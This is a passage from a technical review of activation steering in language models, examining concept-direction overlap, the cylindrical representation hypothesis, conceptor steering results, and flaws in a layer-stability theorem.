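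When concept directions overlap, steering one concept can change the scores of others. For example, if three unit vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the cosine between any two is −0.5, so adding one unit of the first concept lowers the scores of the other two by half a unit each. Gao and colleagues use a similar example, with three concepts that vary independently but only two dimensions to represent them. Choosing an inner product that makes separable concepts perpendicular, as Park and colleagues did, can't remove all the overlap here, because d dimensions hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions under any inner product.

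The overlap could still be small despite this limit, though. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/64, or 0.016. If 20 other concepts are active at unit strength, their random overlaps change a given concept's score by about √20/64, or 0.07. With 1,000 active concepts, the change is about 0.49. Overlap might hardly matter if concept directions were random and few concepts were active at once.

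Related concepts seem to overlap much more than that. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the 20 directions along which a model's activations vary most across sentences chosen for a concept. They measured the overlap between two concepts as the mean squared cosine between their sets of directions, which is 0 for perpendicular sets and 1 for identical ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment and depression scored 0.318, and each scored about 0.1 with political leaning. Two random sets would score about 0.005. Some of the shared variation may come from wording or topic, but steering along these directions would still disturb it.

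### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

Gao and colleagues ask what overlap does to a single input. Take the hidden state for the model's normal answer to a prompt and the state for a fluent answer that also expresses the target concept. The difference vector between them, Δh, usually contains more than the target concept, because the two answers also differ in other ways. The hypothesis treats it as a weighted sum of concept directions, which may overlap:

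Δh = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

Gao and colleagues call the direction of Δh the central axis. Each contribution to Δh has a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it. The parts along the axis add up to the length of Δh, and the perpendicular parts cancel because Δh has no component perpendicular to itself.

The ideal steering vector for this input would point along the axis. In practice, people average over many other inputs, so their vector points partly away from it. Gao and colleagues describe this deviation within a "normal plane" perpendicular to the axis. The plane contains the perpendicular part of the target concept and the leading principal direction of the competing concepts' perpendicular parts. Sensitive sectors are the ranges of angle in this plane where the deviation strengthens the target concept more than the competing ones. At other angles, the deviation strengthens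 the competing concepts, and the target appears late or not at all. The axis, plane and sectors form a kind of cylinder that is different for each input.

The size of the deviation is easy to estimate once Δh is known. If the axis is (1, 0) and the steering vector is (3, −1), subtracting the component along the axis leaves (0, −1), which has length 1. This length is an upper limit for the deviation within the normal plane, because the plane covers only two of the 4,095 dimensions (out of 4,096) that are perpendicular to the axis. The estimate requires a state that already expresses the concept. Gao and colleagues obtain one by adding an instruction to the prompt, so the estimate is more useful for explaining failures than for preventing them.

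The sector is harder to find, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same Δh. With 5,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, there are at least 904 independent ways to change the weights without changing the sum. Suppose a model has two dimensions and three concepts. Inputs A and B have different mixtures but the same Δh, and we steer both with (3, −1). In two dimensions the normal plane is a line, so the deviation can only point up or down.

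| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the target, direction (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 |
| Weight of a competitor, direction (0.6, −0.8) | 5 | 1 |
| Weight of a third concept, direction (1, 0) | 0 | 4.8 |
| Difference vector | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Off-axis parts of target and competitor | 4 and −4 | 0.8 and −0.8 |
| Push along the axis | 3 | 3 |
| Off-axis effect | −8 | −1.6 |
| Total | −5 | 1.4 |

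The off-axis effect is the deviation times the target's off-axis part, minus the deviation times the competitor's. For input A, this is (−1)(4) − (−1)(−4) = −8. If we simplify by assuming that the concept appears whenever the total is positive, the same steering vector works on input B and fails on input A, which we could not have predicted from the difference vector and the steering vector alone.

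Gao and colleagues claim more in their proof than this example shows. They choose two mixtures in which the off-axis effect has opposite signs, by letting the competitors' combined off-axis strength exceed the target's in one and fall short of it in the other. But they showed earlier that the perpendicular parts cancel, so the competitors' combined strength must equal the target's. If the target's weight is positive, the sign then depends on the target's own direction, which is fixed by hypothesis, and the hidden mixture affects only the size of the effect. Changes in size are enough to make some inputs fail, but someone who knew the target's direction could predict more than the theorem suggests.

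The hypothesis also keeps much of the linear representation hypothesis, which it is meant to correct. Each concept still has a fixed direction that all inputs share, and moving along it still changes the concept in the output. Gao and colleagues drop only the requirement that independent concepts be perpendicular. If honesty had no fixed direction, both hypotheses would be wrong about it.

### Experiments on 100 concepts

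Gao and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a conceptual framework that can't be verified directly, so they test its consequences. They took 100 concepts covering text, code and mathematics, such as C/C++ syntax, from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. For each concept, they built a steering vector from 100 pairs of answers, one normal and one written under an instruction to express the concept. They steered Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B chat at two layers each, and a larger model labelled every answer as normal, related to the concept or corrupted. A human annotator checked 102 of the labels and found 94 per cent correct.

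One experiment shrank the off-axis part of each steering vector in 25 steps and tried 25 strengths at each step. When more of the off-axis part remained, both the concept and corrupted answers appeared at lower strengths. Removing it entirely gave the most stable answers. This fits the hypothesis, but shrinking one part of a vector also shortens the whole vector, and almost any theory would predict that a shorter vector needs a higher strength to produce either effect.

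Gao and colleagues tested the claim about sectors more directly by recording the strength at which each concept first appeared for 50 questions per concept. If the difference vector determined the sector, the concept should appear at similar strengths for questions with similar difference vectors. But the correlation was −0.034 in Gemma 2B and 0.019 in Qwen 2.5 14B, and neither differed significantly from zero. This is good evidence that difference vectors alone don't predict the strength at which a concept will appear for a single input. It is weaker evidence for sectors, because a noisy measure of when the concept appears would also give a correlation near zero.

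Their test of whether the axis determines the normal plane is less convincing. They measured steerability as the rise in the success rate per unit length of the steering vector, and fitted it to a product of powers of sin θ and cos θ, where θ is the angle between the steering vector and the axis. The correlation had the single peak they predicted, but they chose the exponents to fit the data.

Gao and colleagues also mapped the region around individual inputs. For each input, they optimized 20 steering vectors of increasing length to make a chosen answer likely and the original answer unlikely. They used the first principal direction of these vectors as the axis and the next two to define the normal plane. Across 2,451 cases in Gemma 2B, the three directions explained 95 per cent of the variance, and the first alone explained 79 per cent. But a dominant first direction is to be expected,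 because every optimization started from a multiple of the same difference vector.

The mean loss, which measures how far the model is from giving the chosen answer, varied by 0.51 with the angle around the axis, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen cylinders. It varied by 6.05 along the axis, compared with 1.59 for the random cylinders. The angle therefore seems to matter, though on average much less than the distance along the axis. In one case, the model expressed the concept in both kinds of sector at moderate strength, but only in the sensitive sector at higher strengths.

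Gao and colleagues also found a trade-off between expressing the concept and corrupting the answer when they steered different tokens. But the answers were at most 32 tokens long. Most of the concepts are also easy to see in a text, so steering may work differently for honesty and fairness.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

Overlapping directions cause problems, and some concepts may not have a single direction at all. Gao and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2025) for features that models represent as circles. The days of the week are the standard example. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are about 51 degrees apart, and no projection onto a single direction keeps them equally spaced. For example, projecting onto the direction of Monday separates Monday from Tuesday by 0.38 but gives Thursday and Friday the same score of −0.90.

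A single direction also fails to steer from each day to the next. The seven difference vectors, from Monday to Tuesday and so on, point in seven directions and add up to zero, so their mean gives no direction to steer along. On a circle of radius 1, adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday moves it about 18 degrees back towards Wednesday and to a distance of 1.76 from the centre. Steering every day to the next requires a rotation, which moves each day by a different vector.

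A spectral analysis would at least reveal the problem. The two singular values of this difference matrix are equal, so the spectral gap, measured as the difference between them, is zero. The stability theorem of Tian and colleagues therefore gives no bound on how far the leading direction can turn.

### Directions under conditions

A direction that fails on some inputs can still work well for a particular purpose. The positive and negative examples used to find it often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the concept, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the direction may encode these artifacts. Labels alone don't remove these artifacts, but they make it possible to construct better contrasts and test the direction on new examples.

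Whether one direction is enough to represent a concept such as depression can depend on what the concept is contrasted with. In *The Geometry of Conceptors*, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared sentences expressing symptoms of depression with several alternatives in Llama 3.1 8B. When the alternatives explicitly said that the symptom was absent, the mean-difference direction captured 80 per cent of the contrast for held-out kinds of symptom. When the alternatives described a flourishing person, it captured only 23 per cent, and a filter using ten directions raised this to 67 per cent.

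The second condition is to check a direction before using it. Braun found that steering is more reliable when the difference vectors agree in direction and the two classes are well separated. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also compares steerability with measures of separation. Braun also found that different styles of training prompt produce clearly different vectors for the same behaviour, and that these vectors work about equally well. This is a problem for the idea that each behaviour has one true direction, but a direction doesn't have to be the only one to be useful for steering.

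### Conceptors

When one direction isn't enough to represent a concept, a conceptor can keep every direction to a degree that depends on how much the activations vary along it. This avoids having to justify a cut-off, which would be necessary if only the first few principal directions were kept. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors in 2014 to control recurrent neural networks.

To build one, we collect hidden states x for a concept and compute their correlation matrix R, which is the average of xxᵀ. The conceptor C is the matrix that minimizes

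average of ‖x − Cx‖² + a⁻² ‖C‖²

The first term rewards C for reproducing the hidden states, and the second penalizes large entries in C. The number a is the aperture, which sets the balance between the two. Along an eigenvector of R with eigenvalue r, scaling by a factor g costs r(1 − g)² + a⁻²g². Setting the derivative to zero gives

g = r / (r + a⁻²)

The conceptor therefore has the same eigenvectors as R and scales each of them by this factor. Suppose the eigenvalues are 9, 1 and 0.1.

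| Eigenvalue r | Factor at a = 0.1 | Factor at a = 1 | Factor at a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.083 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.909 |

At a = 1, the conceptor keeps most of the first direction, half of the second and little of the third. At a = 10, it leaves the hidden state almost unchanged. At a = 0.1, it scales each direction by a small factor nearly proportional to its eigenvalue, so multiplying the result by a constant gives a filter dominated by the first direction.

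The simplest way to steer with a conceptor is to replace the hidden state h with βCh, where β sets the strength. With a = 1 and β = 1, the state (2, 2, 2) becomes (1.8, 1, 0.18), while (−2, 2, 2) becomes (−1.8, 1, 0.18). If the first direction stands for sentiment, the filter keeps positive text positive and negative text negative, whereas adding a vector shifts both the same way. The filter can make sentiment more prominent relative to other features, but it doesn't favor positive or negative sentiment unless the examples used to build it do.

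### Tests of conceptor steering, 2024 to 2026

In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) tested conceptors on simple word tasks, such as turning *go* into *went*. They built each conceptor from examples of one task and compared it with adding the average hidden state for that task. In GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, addition gave the right past tense 69.7 per cent of the time, a mean-centred version of addition 83.3 per cent, and the conceptor 91.6 per cent. For translation from English to French, the figures were 18.9, 34.3 and 59.0 per cent. Conceptors also beat plain addition on every task in the larger GPT-NeoX. These are large gains on tasks with clear answers, although Postmus and Abreu picked the best settings for each method and left the effect on general abilities to future work.

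Later tests used less clear-cut concepts. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) built conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression, each from 100 sentence pairs with both sides of the concept pooled. They counted how often a classifier found more of the concept in the steered answer than in the unsteered one. On 500 new prompts to Gemma 2 2B, this happened 68 per cent of the time for sentiment with conceptors and 56 per cent with either additive baseline. For political leaning, the figures were 53 and 50 per cent. The advantage was modest outside sentiment, and neither baseline used the usual mean difference between the two sides. One added the average of all the training sentences, and the other first subtracted the average of random sentences from that average.

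In the same paper, a gentle version of conceptor steering, which mixes the filtered state with the original, produced degenerate text in 13 per cent of settings, compared with 58 per cent for simple addition and 30 per cent for the other baseline. Replacing the state outright produced degenerate text in 38 per cent of settings but steered better, with a median win rate for sentiment of 52 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the gentle version. Conceptors can therefore produce degenerate text less often or steer better than these baselines, but the paper doesn't show that a typical setting does both.

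Unlike an additive vector, a conceptor can only scale what is already in the hidden state, so it can't add positive sentiment to a state that has none. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also argue that a conceptor can achieve anything an additive vector can. Their evidence is that its leading directions capture at least 95 per cent of the mean difference for sentiment in the Gemma models, but capturing that difference doesn't enable a conceptor to add what is missing.

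*The Geometry of Conceptors* contains the fairest test so far. It covers five models, with 596 new inputs for each, and its baselines include the usual mean difference. A language model judged whether the steered answer expressed the input's own side of the concept more strongly than the unsteered answer did, and ties counted against steering.

| Method | Average win rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Full conceptor | 47.1 |
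| Conceptor with only its leading direction | 50.1 |
| Adding the mean difference | 13.4 |
| Prompting | 74.4 |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 75.1 |

The conceptors clearly beat the mean difference, but the extra directions didn't help, since the filter with only the leading direction did slightly better than the full one. This gives some support to principal directions, although the matrix here is the activation covariance of sentences from both sides, not the difference matrix of Tian and colleagues. Prompting beat every form of steering by a wide margin, so these results give little reason to steer when a prompt works.

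The extra directions did help in a test on activations alone. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues amplified hidden states and used a classifier to see whether positive examples became more positive and negative ones more negative. Both changes occurred on average in all 30 conditions with 20 directions, but in only 10 with one direction. But the component that separates the two means told the sides apart better than the 20 directions did in 25 of 30 comparisons. Additional directions seem to preserve more of what a sentence contains, which is useful only for some purposes.

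Conceptors may also work outside language. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) applies them to models that control robots. On 18 tasks that the robot already did well, a conceptor built from successful attempts never lowered the success rate below the baseline. But this result uses the best of six settings for each task, so it shows that a harmless setting exists, but not that it can be identified in advance.

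### Five disputed questions

Those who rely on principal directions, those who reject any single direction and those who would use directions under conditions disagree on five questions:

1. How much do the stability theorem and the measurements establish about the path of a concept through a trained model?
2. Do the leading directions correspond to human concepts, or to whatever else varies among the chosen inputs?
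3. Does a stable direction steer a model reliably on individual inputs as well as on average?
4. Does editing a direction reduce differences in outcome between groups of people?
5. Does a direction with a human name correctly describe what the model is computing?

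## How much stability the theorem and the measurements establish

Tian and colleagues measure the leading directions of adjacent layers and show that they are far more alike than they would be by chance. They also claim that their theorem guarantees this stability, and that the network carries a concept's direction from the input to the output. But the theorem is false as stated, although a weaker version holds, and the measurements don't show how far the direction has turned by the last layer. The calculations below start from their published figures and are new except where credited to them.

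### The size of the bound

The theorem bounds the sine of the turn by the total disturbance, δ + √η + √ζ, times σ₁/γ′. If the singular values are about the same at the next layer, this factor is about ρ/(ρ − 1), where ρ is the first singular value divided by the second. The table gives the factor for each model and the angle corresponding to the mean cosine. The first figure in each cell is for diverse prompts and the second is for prompts that share a long prefix.

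| Model | Gap ratio ρ | Factor | Mean cosine, adjacent layers | Angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.83 / 1.33 | 2.2 / 4.0 | 0.853 / 0.793 | 31.5 / 37.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.76 / 1.31 | 2.3 / 4.2 | 0.847 / 0.763 | 32.1 / 40.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.67 / 1.29 | 2.5 / 4.4 | 0.881 / 0.795 | 28.2 / 37.3 |
| Wizard-Vicuna 30B | 1.59 / 1.36 | 2.7 / 3.8 | 0.785 / 0.705 | 38.3 / 45.2 |

The theory requires the first singular value to be far larger than the second, and 1.83 times as large doesn't meet that condition. The bound no longer restricts the angle once the disturbance exceeds 0.45 with a factor of 2.2, or 0.25 with a factor of 4.0. The measured turns also imply that the disturbance isn't small. A turn of 31.5 degrees has a sine of 0.52, so if the bound is correct, the disturbance in a typical layer of Qwen must be at least 0.24.

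A direction can be stable even when the bound is loose, because the bound allows for the worst possible disturbance, one aimed precisely at tilting the leading direction. *Random perturbation of low rank matrices* (2013) shows that the classical bounds improve significantly when the disturbance is random and the original matrix has low rank. This matters in practice because the classical theorem requires a disturbance smaller than the gap, a condition that many applications violate, as *Matrix Perturbation* (2023) points out. These results are a good reason not to read the factors in the table as predictions. But they also mean that the evidence for stability has to come from the measured cosines rather than the theorem, and the measurements of context incoherence show that the disturbances in these models are not very random.

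### Drift across the whole network

The random-walk estimate of 32 degrees for a whole network assumes 5.7 degrees per layer, but Tian and colleagues measured about 32 degrees between one layer and the next. With 31.5 degrees per layer, the same square-root formula gives more than 90 degrees after nine layers and 178 degrees after 32 layers.

The formula is only meant for small angles. For larger ones, it is better to multiply the cosines, since independent turns in a space with thousands of dimensions hardly ever cancel or reinforce one another. Qwen's 28 layers have 27 steps between them, and 0.853 to the power of 27 is about 0.014, which is close to the cosine between two random directions. The random-walk argument was meant to show that the path is stable, but with the measured turns it implies that almost nothing of the original direction remains at the end.

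The mean also doesn't show how much the layers differ. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cosines have a mean of 0.847 and a standard deviation of 0.139. Twenty-seven steps with a cosine of 0.90 and four with a cosine of 0.49 (a turn of 61 degrees) would produce almost exactly these figures. Tian and colleagues say that most layers exceed 0.85, which fits a pattern of many small turns and a few large ones. In the first version of their paper, the similarity between adjacent layers in Idefics2 8B rose with depth to nearly 0.95. A direction might therefore be fairly stable in the later layers even if it changed a lot in the earlier ones.

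The best defense of the theory is that the turns may not be independent. Suppose each layer's direction is a shared underlying direction plus an independent deviation. Then the first and last layers would have the same cosine as adjacent layers, 0.853, because the deviations don't accumulate. Adjacent cosines can't distinguish this case from one in which the direction is lost. The cosine between the first and last layers' leading directions could, but Tian and colleagues don't report it.

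*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) comes closest to measuring this stability. Henry computed the mean-difference direction at every layer for 17 concepts in 29 models. He then divided each network into regions, each around a peak in the separation between the concept's two classes, with an average of 2.2 regions per concept. The cosine between the directions at a region's first and last layers averaged 0.285, or 73 degrees. Estimation error can't explain this, since Henry estimates that error alone would produce a cosine of 0.970.

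These results are evidence against the idea that the direction only fluctuates slightly. Henry found an average cosine of 0.828 between a region's last layer and the layer after it, close to the values of Tian and colleagues, so adjacent layers can be this similar even in models where the direction turns a long way. Henry's evidence is also limited, because the mean difference need not equal the leading singular vector and he didn't compare the direction at the end of a region with the one at the output. He also withdrew several claims from the first version of his paper.

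*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tracked an actual change to the hidden state instead of estimating a new direction at each layer. The experiment used a separate trained steering vector for each layer. Injecting one vector shifted the hidden states in later layers, but the shift soon became nearly perpendicular to those layers' own steering vectors. Yet at the final layer, the shifts from different injection points were similar, with cosines of at least 0.75, except for the shift from the vector injected at that layer. Different directions at different depths can apparently lead to much the same result. This is somewhat encouraging for steering, but it isn't the stable path that Tian and colleagues describe.

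### Context incoherence

The interference ratio of 2.7 to 2.9 is meant to show that the pushes from different contexts scatter. It divides the average length of a push by the typical size of the pushes along the line where they are strongest. If all the pushes lay along one line and had the same length, the ratio would be 1, and Tian and colleagues use this as their baseline. The other end of the scale is just as important. For M pushes of equal length with no preferred direction in d dimensions, the ratio is about

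1 / (1/√M + 1/√d)

With 80 samples and 4,096 dimensions, the ratio for random pushes is 7.8. Squaring the ratio and taking the reciprocal gives the share of the total squared push that lies along the strongest line. This share is 1.6 per cent for random pushes. For the measured ratios, it is about eight times as large, at 12 to 14 per cent, or somewhat less if the pushes differ in length.

Tian and colleagues describe the result as "substantial but not perfect incoherence" and consider it sufficient for their bound. They may be right, because the theorem requires a small η rather than random pushes, and η depends on the length of the pushes as well as on how they scatter. If each push has length 0.5, a ratio of 2.8 makes √η about 0.18. With Qwen's factor of 2.2, this term alone allows a turn of 23 degrees, compared with 8 degrees for fully random pushes.

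Some of the concentrated push may also be harmless. A push along v₁ changes the difference vector's length but not its direction, yet η still includes it. If the strongest line is close to v₁, the bound overstates the risk. Tian and colleagues could check this by removing the component along v₁ before computing the ratio. As things stand, the pushes scatter enough to rule out the worst case, but much less than in the random model used to justify the condition.

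### Errors in the proof

The most serious error is the assumption that the average Jacobian J maps the old leading direction v₁ to the leading direction of the transformed matrix. A small example shows why this fails. Let the difference vectors be (1.8, 0) and (0, 1), so that v₁ is (1, 0) and the gap ratio is 1.8, close to the measured values. Let the layer map every vector (x, y) to (x + 0.3y, y).

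The layer maps (1, 0) to itself, so δ is zero. It applies the same linear map to every pair, so η and ζ are zero too, and the theorem implies that the leading direction doesn't turn. But the new difference vectors are (1.8, 0) and (0.3, 1), and their leading direction is 7.2 degrees from the old one. It turns because the second vector now has a component along the first axis. The final bound therefore fails, as does the step in the proof. The discrepancy shrinks as the gap grows but is never zero for a finite gap.

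The actual turn can also be much larger than the theorem's limit. In the earlier example of a layer that doubles the second coordinate, the leading direction changed from (1, 0) to (0, 1) when the difference vectors went from (3, ±2) to (3, ±4). The theorem again limits the turn to zero, but the actual turn is 90 degrees, because J left the old leading direction unchanged and stretched a different one enough to make it dominant.

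The bound can be repaired by comparing the two difference matrices directly. *An exact sin Θ formula for matrix perturbation analysis and its applications* (2020) restates a theorem that limits the sine of the turn to the size of the change in the matrix, divided by the leading singular value of either matrix minus the second singular value of the other. The average Jacobian changes the difference matrix by at most σ₁μ, where μ is the largest fraction by which the layer's average contribution can change any vector. The new bound therefore has much the same form as the old one, with μ in place of δ. In the first example, μ is 0.3 and the new bound limits the turn to 40 degrees, which is correct but loose.

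The repaired theorem places a stronger condition on the model, because μ measures what the layer does to every direction, whereas δ measures only what it does to v₁. With a gap ratio of 1.83 and similar singular values at both layers, μ has to be below 0.45 even if nothing else disturbs the direction. A single singular value of 1.5 in the Jacobian makes μ at least 0.5. In the first version of their paper, Tian and colleagues found that a small subset of the Jacobians' singular values grew with depth in Idefics2 8B, so some layers may not meet this condition. However, the layer's effect on directions in which the difference vectors have no component doesn't matter, which suggests measuring the change in the difference matrix itself.

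The other errors are easier to fix. Wedin's theorem uses a gap between the singular values of two different matrices, which *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) aims to avoid. Tian and colleagues instead divide by the gap between singular values within the later matrix. Doubling their upper bound on the tilt caused by the context and the remainder is enough to correct this.

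In the incoherence term, η is an average over pairs, but the effect of incoherence on the difference matrix also depends on the length of each difference vector. The proof treats every difference vector as a multiple of v₁, and its formula is correct if all the multiples have the same size. If a few pairs have much longer difference vectors than the rest, √η may need to be multiplied by a factor of up to √M, about 9 for 80 samples. A similar factor applies to √ζ if the squared remainders are averaged over the pairs. Treating the vectors as multiples of v₁ is also a rough approximation, because with a gap ratio of 1.83, v₁ accounts for at most 77 per cent of their total squared length.

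In the bound on total drift, Tian and colleagues replace each angle, arcsin ε, with ε. This makes the bound too small, because ε is less than arcsin ε. The difference is negligible for ε = 0.1 and is 1.6 degrees per layer for the measured 0.52. Keeping the arcsines corrects the bound without affecting the rest of the argument.

The mismatch between the difference matrix and the Jacobians matters more, and it is easy to miss because Tian and colleagues use the same symbols for the singular values and vectors of both. If a layer changes nothing, the leading direction of the difference matrix is perfectly stable, but the Jacobian is the identity matrix, which stretches all directions equally and has no leading direction. A stable path through the difference matrices therefore doesn't imply that one path through the Jacobians dominates, which the analogy with power iteration requires. That part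 of the theory would remain unproved even if the stability theorem were fully repaired.

### What residual connections would produce anyway

Almost any direction should look somewhat stable from one layer to the next, because the residual connection copies the hidden state forward. *Deja Vu* (2023) reports that in OPT models, the hidden states before and after a block have a cosine similarity close to 1. The block's contribution is nearly perpendicular to the state and much shorter, except in the first layer. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports similarities above 95 per cent for some late layers and attributes such values to the residual architecture.

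Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, 2024) found that a linear map takes one layer's hidden states to the next layer's almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. The score fell when they removed the residual part. This lends some support to the theorem's linear approximation, but it doesn't show that directions stay the same from layer to layer, because a rotation is also a linear map.

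All of these figures are for whole hidden states, which contain large components that most texts share. Subtracting matched pairs removes much of this shared part, so difference vectors may well rotate more between layers. But the measured stability is easy to reach. If a layer adds a vector perpendicular to a difference vector and 61 per cent as long, the cosine between the old and new difference vectors is 0.853. This would hold for the difference between any two texts, whether or not it corresponded to a concept.

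Tian and colleagues compare the spectral gap with a shuffled baseline, and the real gap is consistently larger, especially in the first few layers. This is their best evidence that the concept itself contributes something. The cosines need the same control, which is to shuffle the pairs, recompute the leading directions and measure how much they turn. If shuffled pairs produced equally stable directions, the stability would still be real and perhaps useful, but it would be a property of transformers rather than of concepts.

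Some evidence suggests that residual connections can't fully explain the stability. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) tested whether they explain the consistent geometry it found across the layers of GPT-2. With random tokens as input, the vectors became 11 times longer in the first layer and 110 times longer by the last. The input vectors had a cosine near zero with those of every later layer, so residual connections don't preserve the input's direction in that model. This also raises a difficulty for Tian and colleagues' theory, which traces concept directions back to the input.

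The growth in length also shows how vectors at neighbouring layers can be highly similar even when the direction drifts far across the whole network. In GPT-2, the vectors become another ten times longer after the first layer. If everything added after that layer is perpendicular to its vector, the final vector still contains the first layer's vector unchanged, but the cosine between the two is only 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees.

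### Whether the shared prefix shows necessity

The shared-prefix experiment addresses the residual baseline better. With the same architecture, the leading directions turned 6 to 9 degrees more per layer with the prefix in all four models, so the choice of contexts does affect stability.

Tian and colleagues go further and call context incoherence "structurally necessary" for a stable path. If it were, the path should break down without it. But with the prefix, the cosines fell by only 0.06 to 0.09 and stayed between 0.705 and 0.795, about nine-tenths of their original values. Tian and colleagues describe Wizard-Vicuna's 0.785 on diverse prompts as stable. By that standard, two of the four models remained stable with the prefix and a third came close.

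Tian and colleagues could plausibly reply that the prefix only reduced incoherence, so stability should be only partly lost, but the experiment then tested a weaker claim. The prefix also changed several things at once. The gap ratio fell by 0.23 to 0.50, which would loosen the bound even if the contexts scattered as before, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts' greater length or different content may have contributed. To separate these causes, they could compare a shared prefix with equally long prefixes that differ from prompt to prompt, and measure the interference ratio in both conditions.

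## Whether the leading directions correspond to human concepts

A leading direction can be stable and still represent something other than the concept it is labeled with. Suppose every matched pair differs by exactly 1 along the concept axis and by a varying amount, averaging zero, along a perpendicular nuisance axis. If the concept is tense, the nuisance could be formality, because some past-tense sentences are more formal than their partners and others less formal. With M pairs, the singular values of the difference matrix are √M along the concept axis and √M times the nuisance's standard deviation along the nuisance axis, so the nuisance is the leading direction when its standard deviation exceeds 1.

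| Standard deviation of the nuisance | Singular values, divided by √M | Gap ratio | Leading direction | Mean-difference direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 2 | Concept | Concept |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 | Nuisance | Concept |

The gap ratio is 2 in both cases, so a spectral gap doesn't identify a concept. Stability doesn't identify one either, because a layer that leaves every hidden state unchanged preserves formality as well as it preserves tense. A spectral principal path labelled "tense" could therefore follow formality through the whole network. The ratios of 1.59 to 1.83 that Tian and colleagues measured on diverse prompts are compatible with either row of the table.

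Anyone who knows which sentence in each pair is in the past tense can tell the two cases apart. The cosine between the leading direction and the mean difference is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The difference vectors also point the same way along the leading direction in the first case, but in opposite ways in the second. Centred PCA returns the formality direction in both cases.

These checks fail if the nuisance doesn't average to zero. If every past-tense sentence is also 1 unit more formal than its counterpart, each difference vector is (1, 1), and both the leading direction and the mean difference are an equal mixture of tense and formality. No calculation on those pairs can separate the two, so the only remedy is to write pairs in which formality doesn't change consistently with tense.

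### Where concepts lie in the unembedding spectrum

In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal looked for concept directions in the spectrum of the unembedding covariance matrix. They had first tested whether the inner product of Park and colleagues, which uses this covariance, helped carry concept directions from one language to another. It beat a simple rotation in 50.3 per cent of comparisons, while a version with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors beat the rotation in 51.0 per cent. Since the real eigenvectors gave no measurable advantage, they asked what those eigenvectors had to do with concepts.

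The study used 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all without instruction tuning. The 27 concepts were ten verb forms, six other grammatical contrasts, seven contrasts of meaning and four language pairs. Each concept's direction was the mean difference across 4 to 228 word pairs at the last layer.

To locate a direction in the spectrum, they order the eigenvectors from largest eigenvalue to smallest. The squared projections of a unit vector onto the eigenvectors add up to 1, so each is a share of the vector's "energy". They then plot the cumulative share of energy against the cumulative share of variance. The Gini deviation is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal, and it is negative if the energy lies mostly in low-variance directions. Suppose there are only two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. The first then accounts for 90 per cent of the variance.

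| Share of energy along the first eigenvector (per cent) | Gini deviation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 |
| 90 | 0 |
| 50 | −0.20 |
| 0 | −0.45 |

A random direction has, on average, equal energy along every eigenvector, as in the third row, so it gets a negative score whenever the eigenvalues are unequal. A negative score alone therefore doesn't show that concepts avoid the high-variance directions.

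The mean score for the concept directions was −0.282, and all 17 models had negative averages. Fifteen other categories of meaning, such as antonyms and animal sounds, gave almost the same result, −0.278. But random directions in these models scored between −0.16 and −0.28. Acharya and colleagues report that concept directions scored lower than random ones in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral 7B and OLMoE, which activates only part of its network for each token. Across all 17 models, concept directions scored 0.082 lower than random ones on average, so random placement would account for about seven-tenths of the −0.282 mean.

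Subtracting paired states might have produced the negative scores by cancelling high-variance components that the two words share. Acharya and colleagues therefore tried two methods that don't use subtraction. Features from sparse autoencoders scored between −0.193 and −0.276 in three models, and linear probes scored −0.167 in Llama 3.2 3B and −0.185 in Qwen 2.5 3B. These results make it unlikely that subtraction explains why the scores are negative. They are weaker evidence that concepts lie closer to the low-variance end than random directions do, because random directions in Qwen 2.5 3B score −0.175 and Llama 3.2 3B is one of the exceptions.

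Static word vectors gave the opposite result. In four models, directions such as the output vector of *accepted* minus that of *accept* scored between 0.046 and 0.103, while differences between random words scored between −0.124 and −0.071. Acharya and colleagues call this contrast a dual geometry and suggest that the model rotates concepts into the low-variance directions as it processes text.

The theory of Park and colleagues offers another explanation for the reversal at the last layer. Under their inner product, multiplying a concept's unembedding direction by the inverse covariance gives its embedding direction. If the covariance has eigenvalues of 9 and 1, for example, an unembedding direction of (3, 1) in the eigenvector basis becomes an embedding direction of (1/3, 1), and the share of energy along the first eigenvector falls from 90 to 10 per cent. Some of the reversal may therefore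 arise because the direction for reading a concept differs from the direction for steering it.

### Steering with the two ends of the spectrum

If high-variance directions carry much of a sentence's grammar, steering along them should damage the text more. Acharya and colleagues tested this by extracting two parts of each concept direction, its components along the top tenth of the eigenvectors and its components along the bottom tenth. They injected each part at four layers of five models, at six strengths, and measured the rise in perplexity (how badly the model predicts a text) on ten Wikipedia passages.

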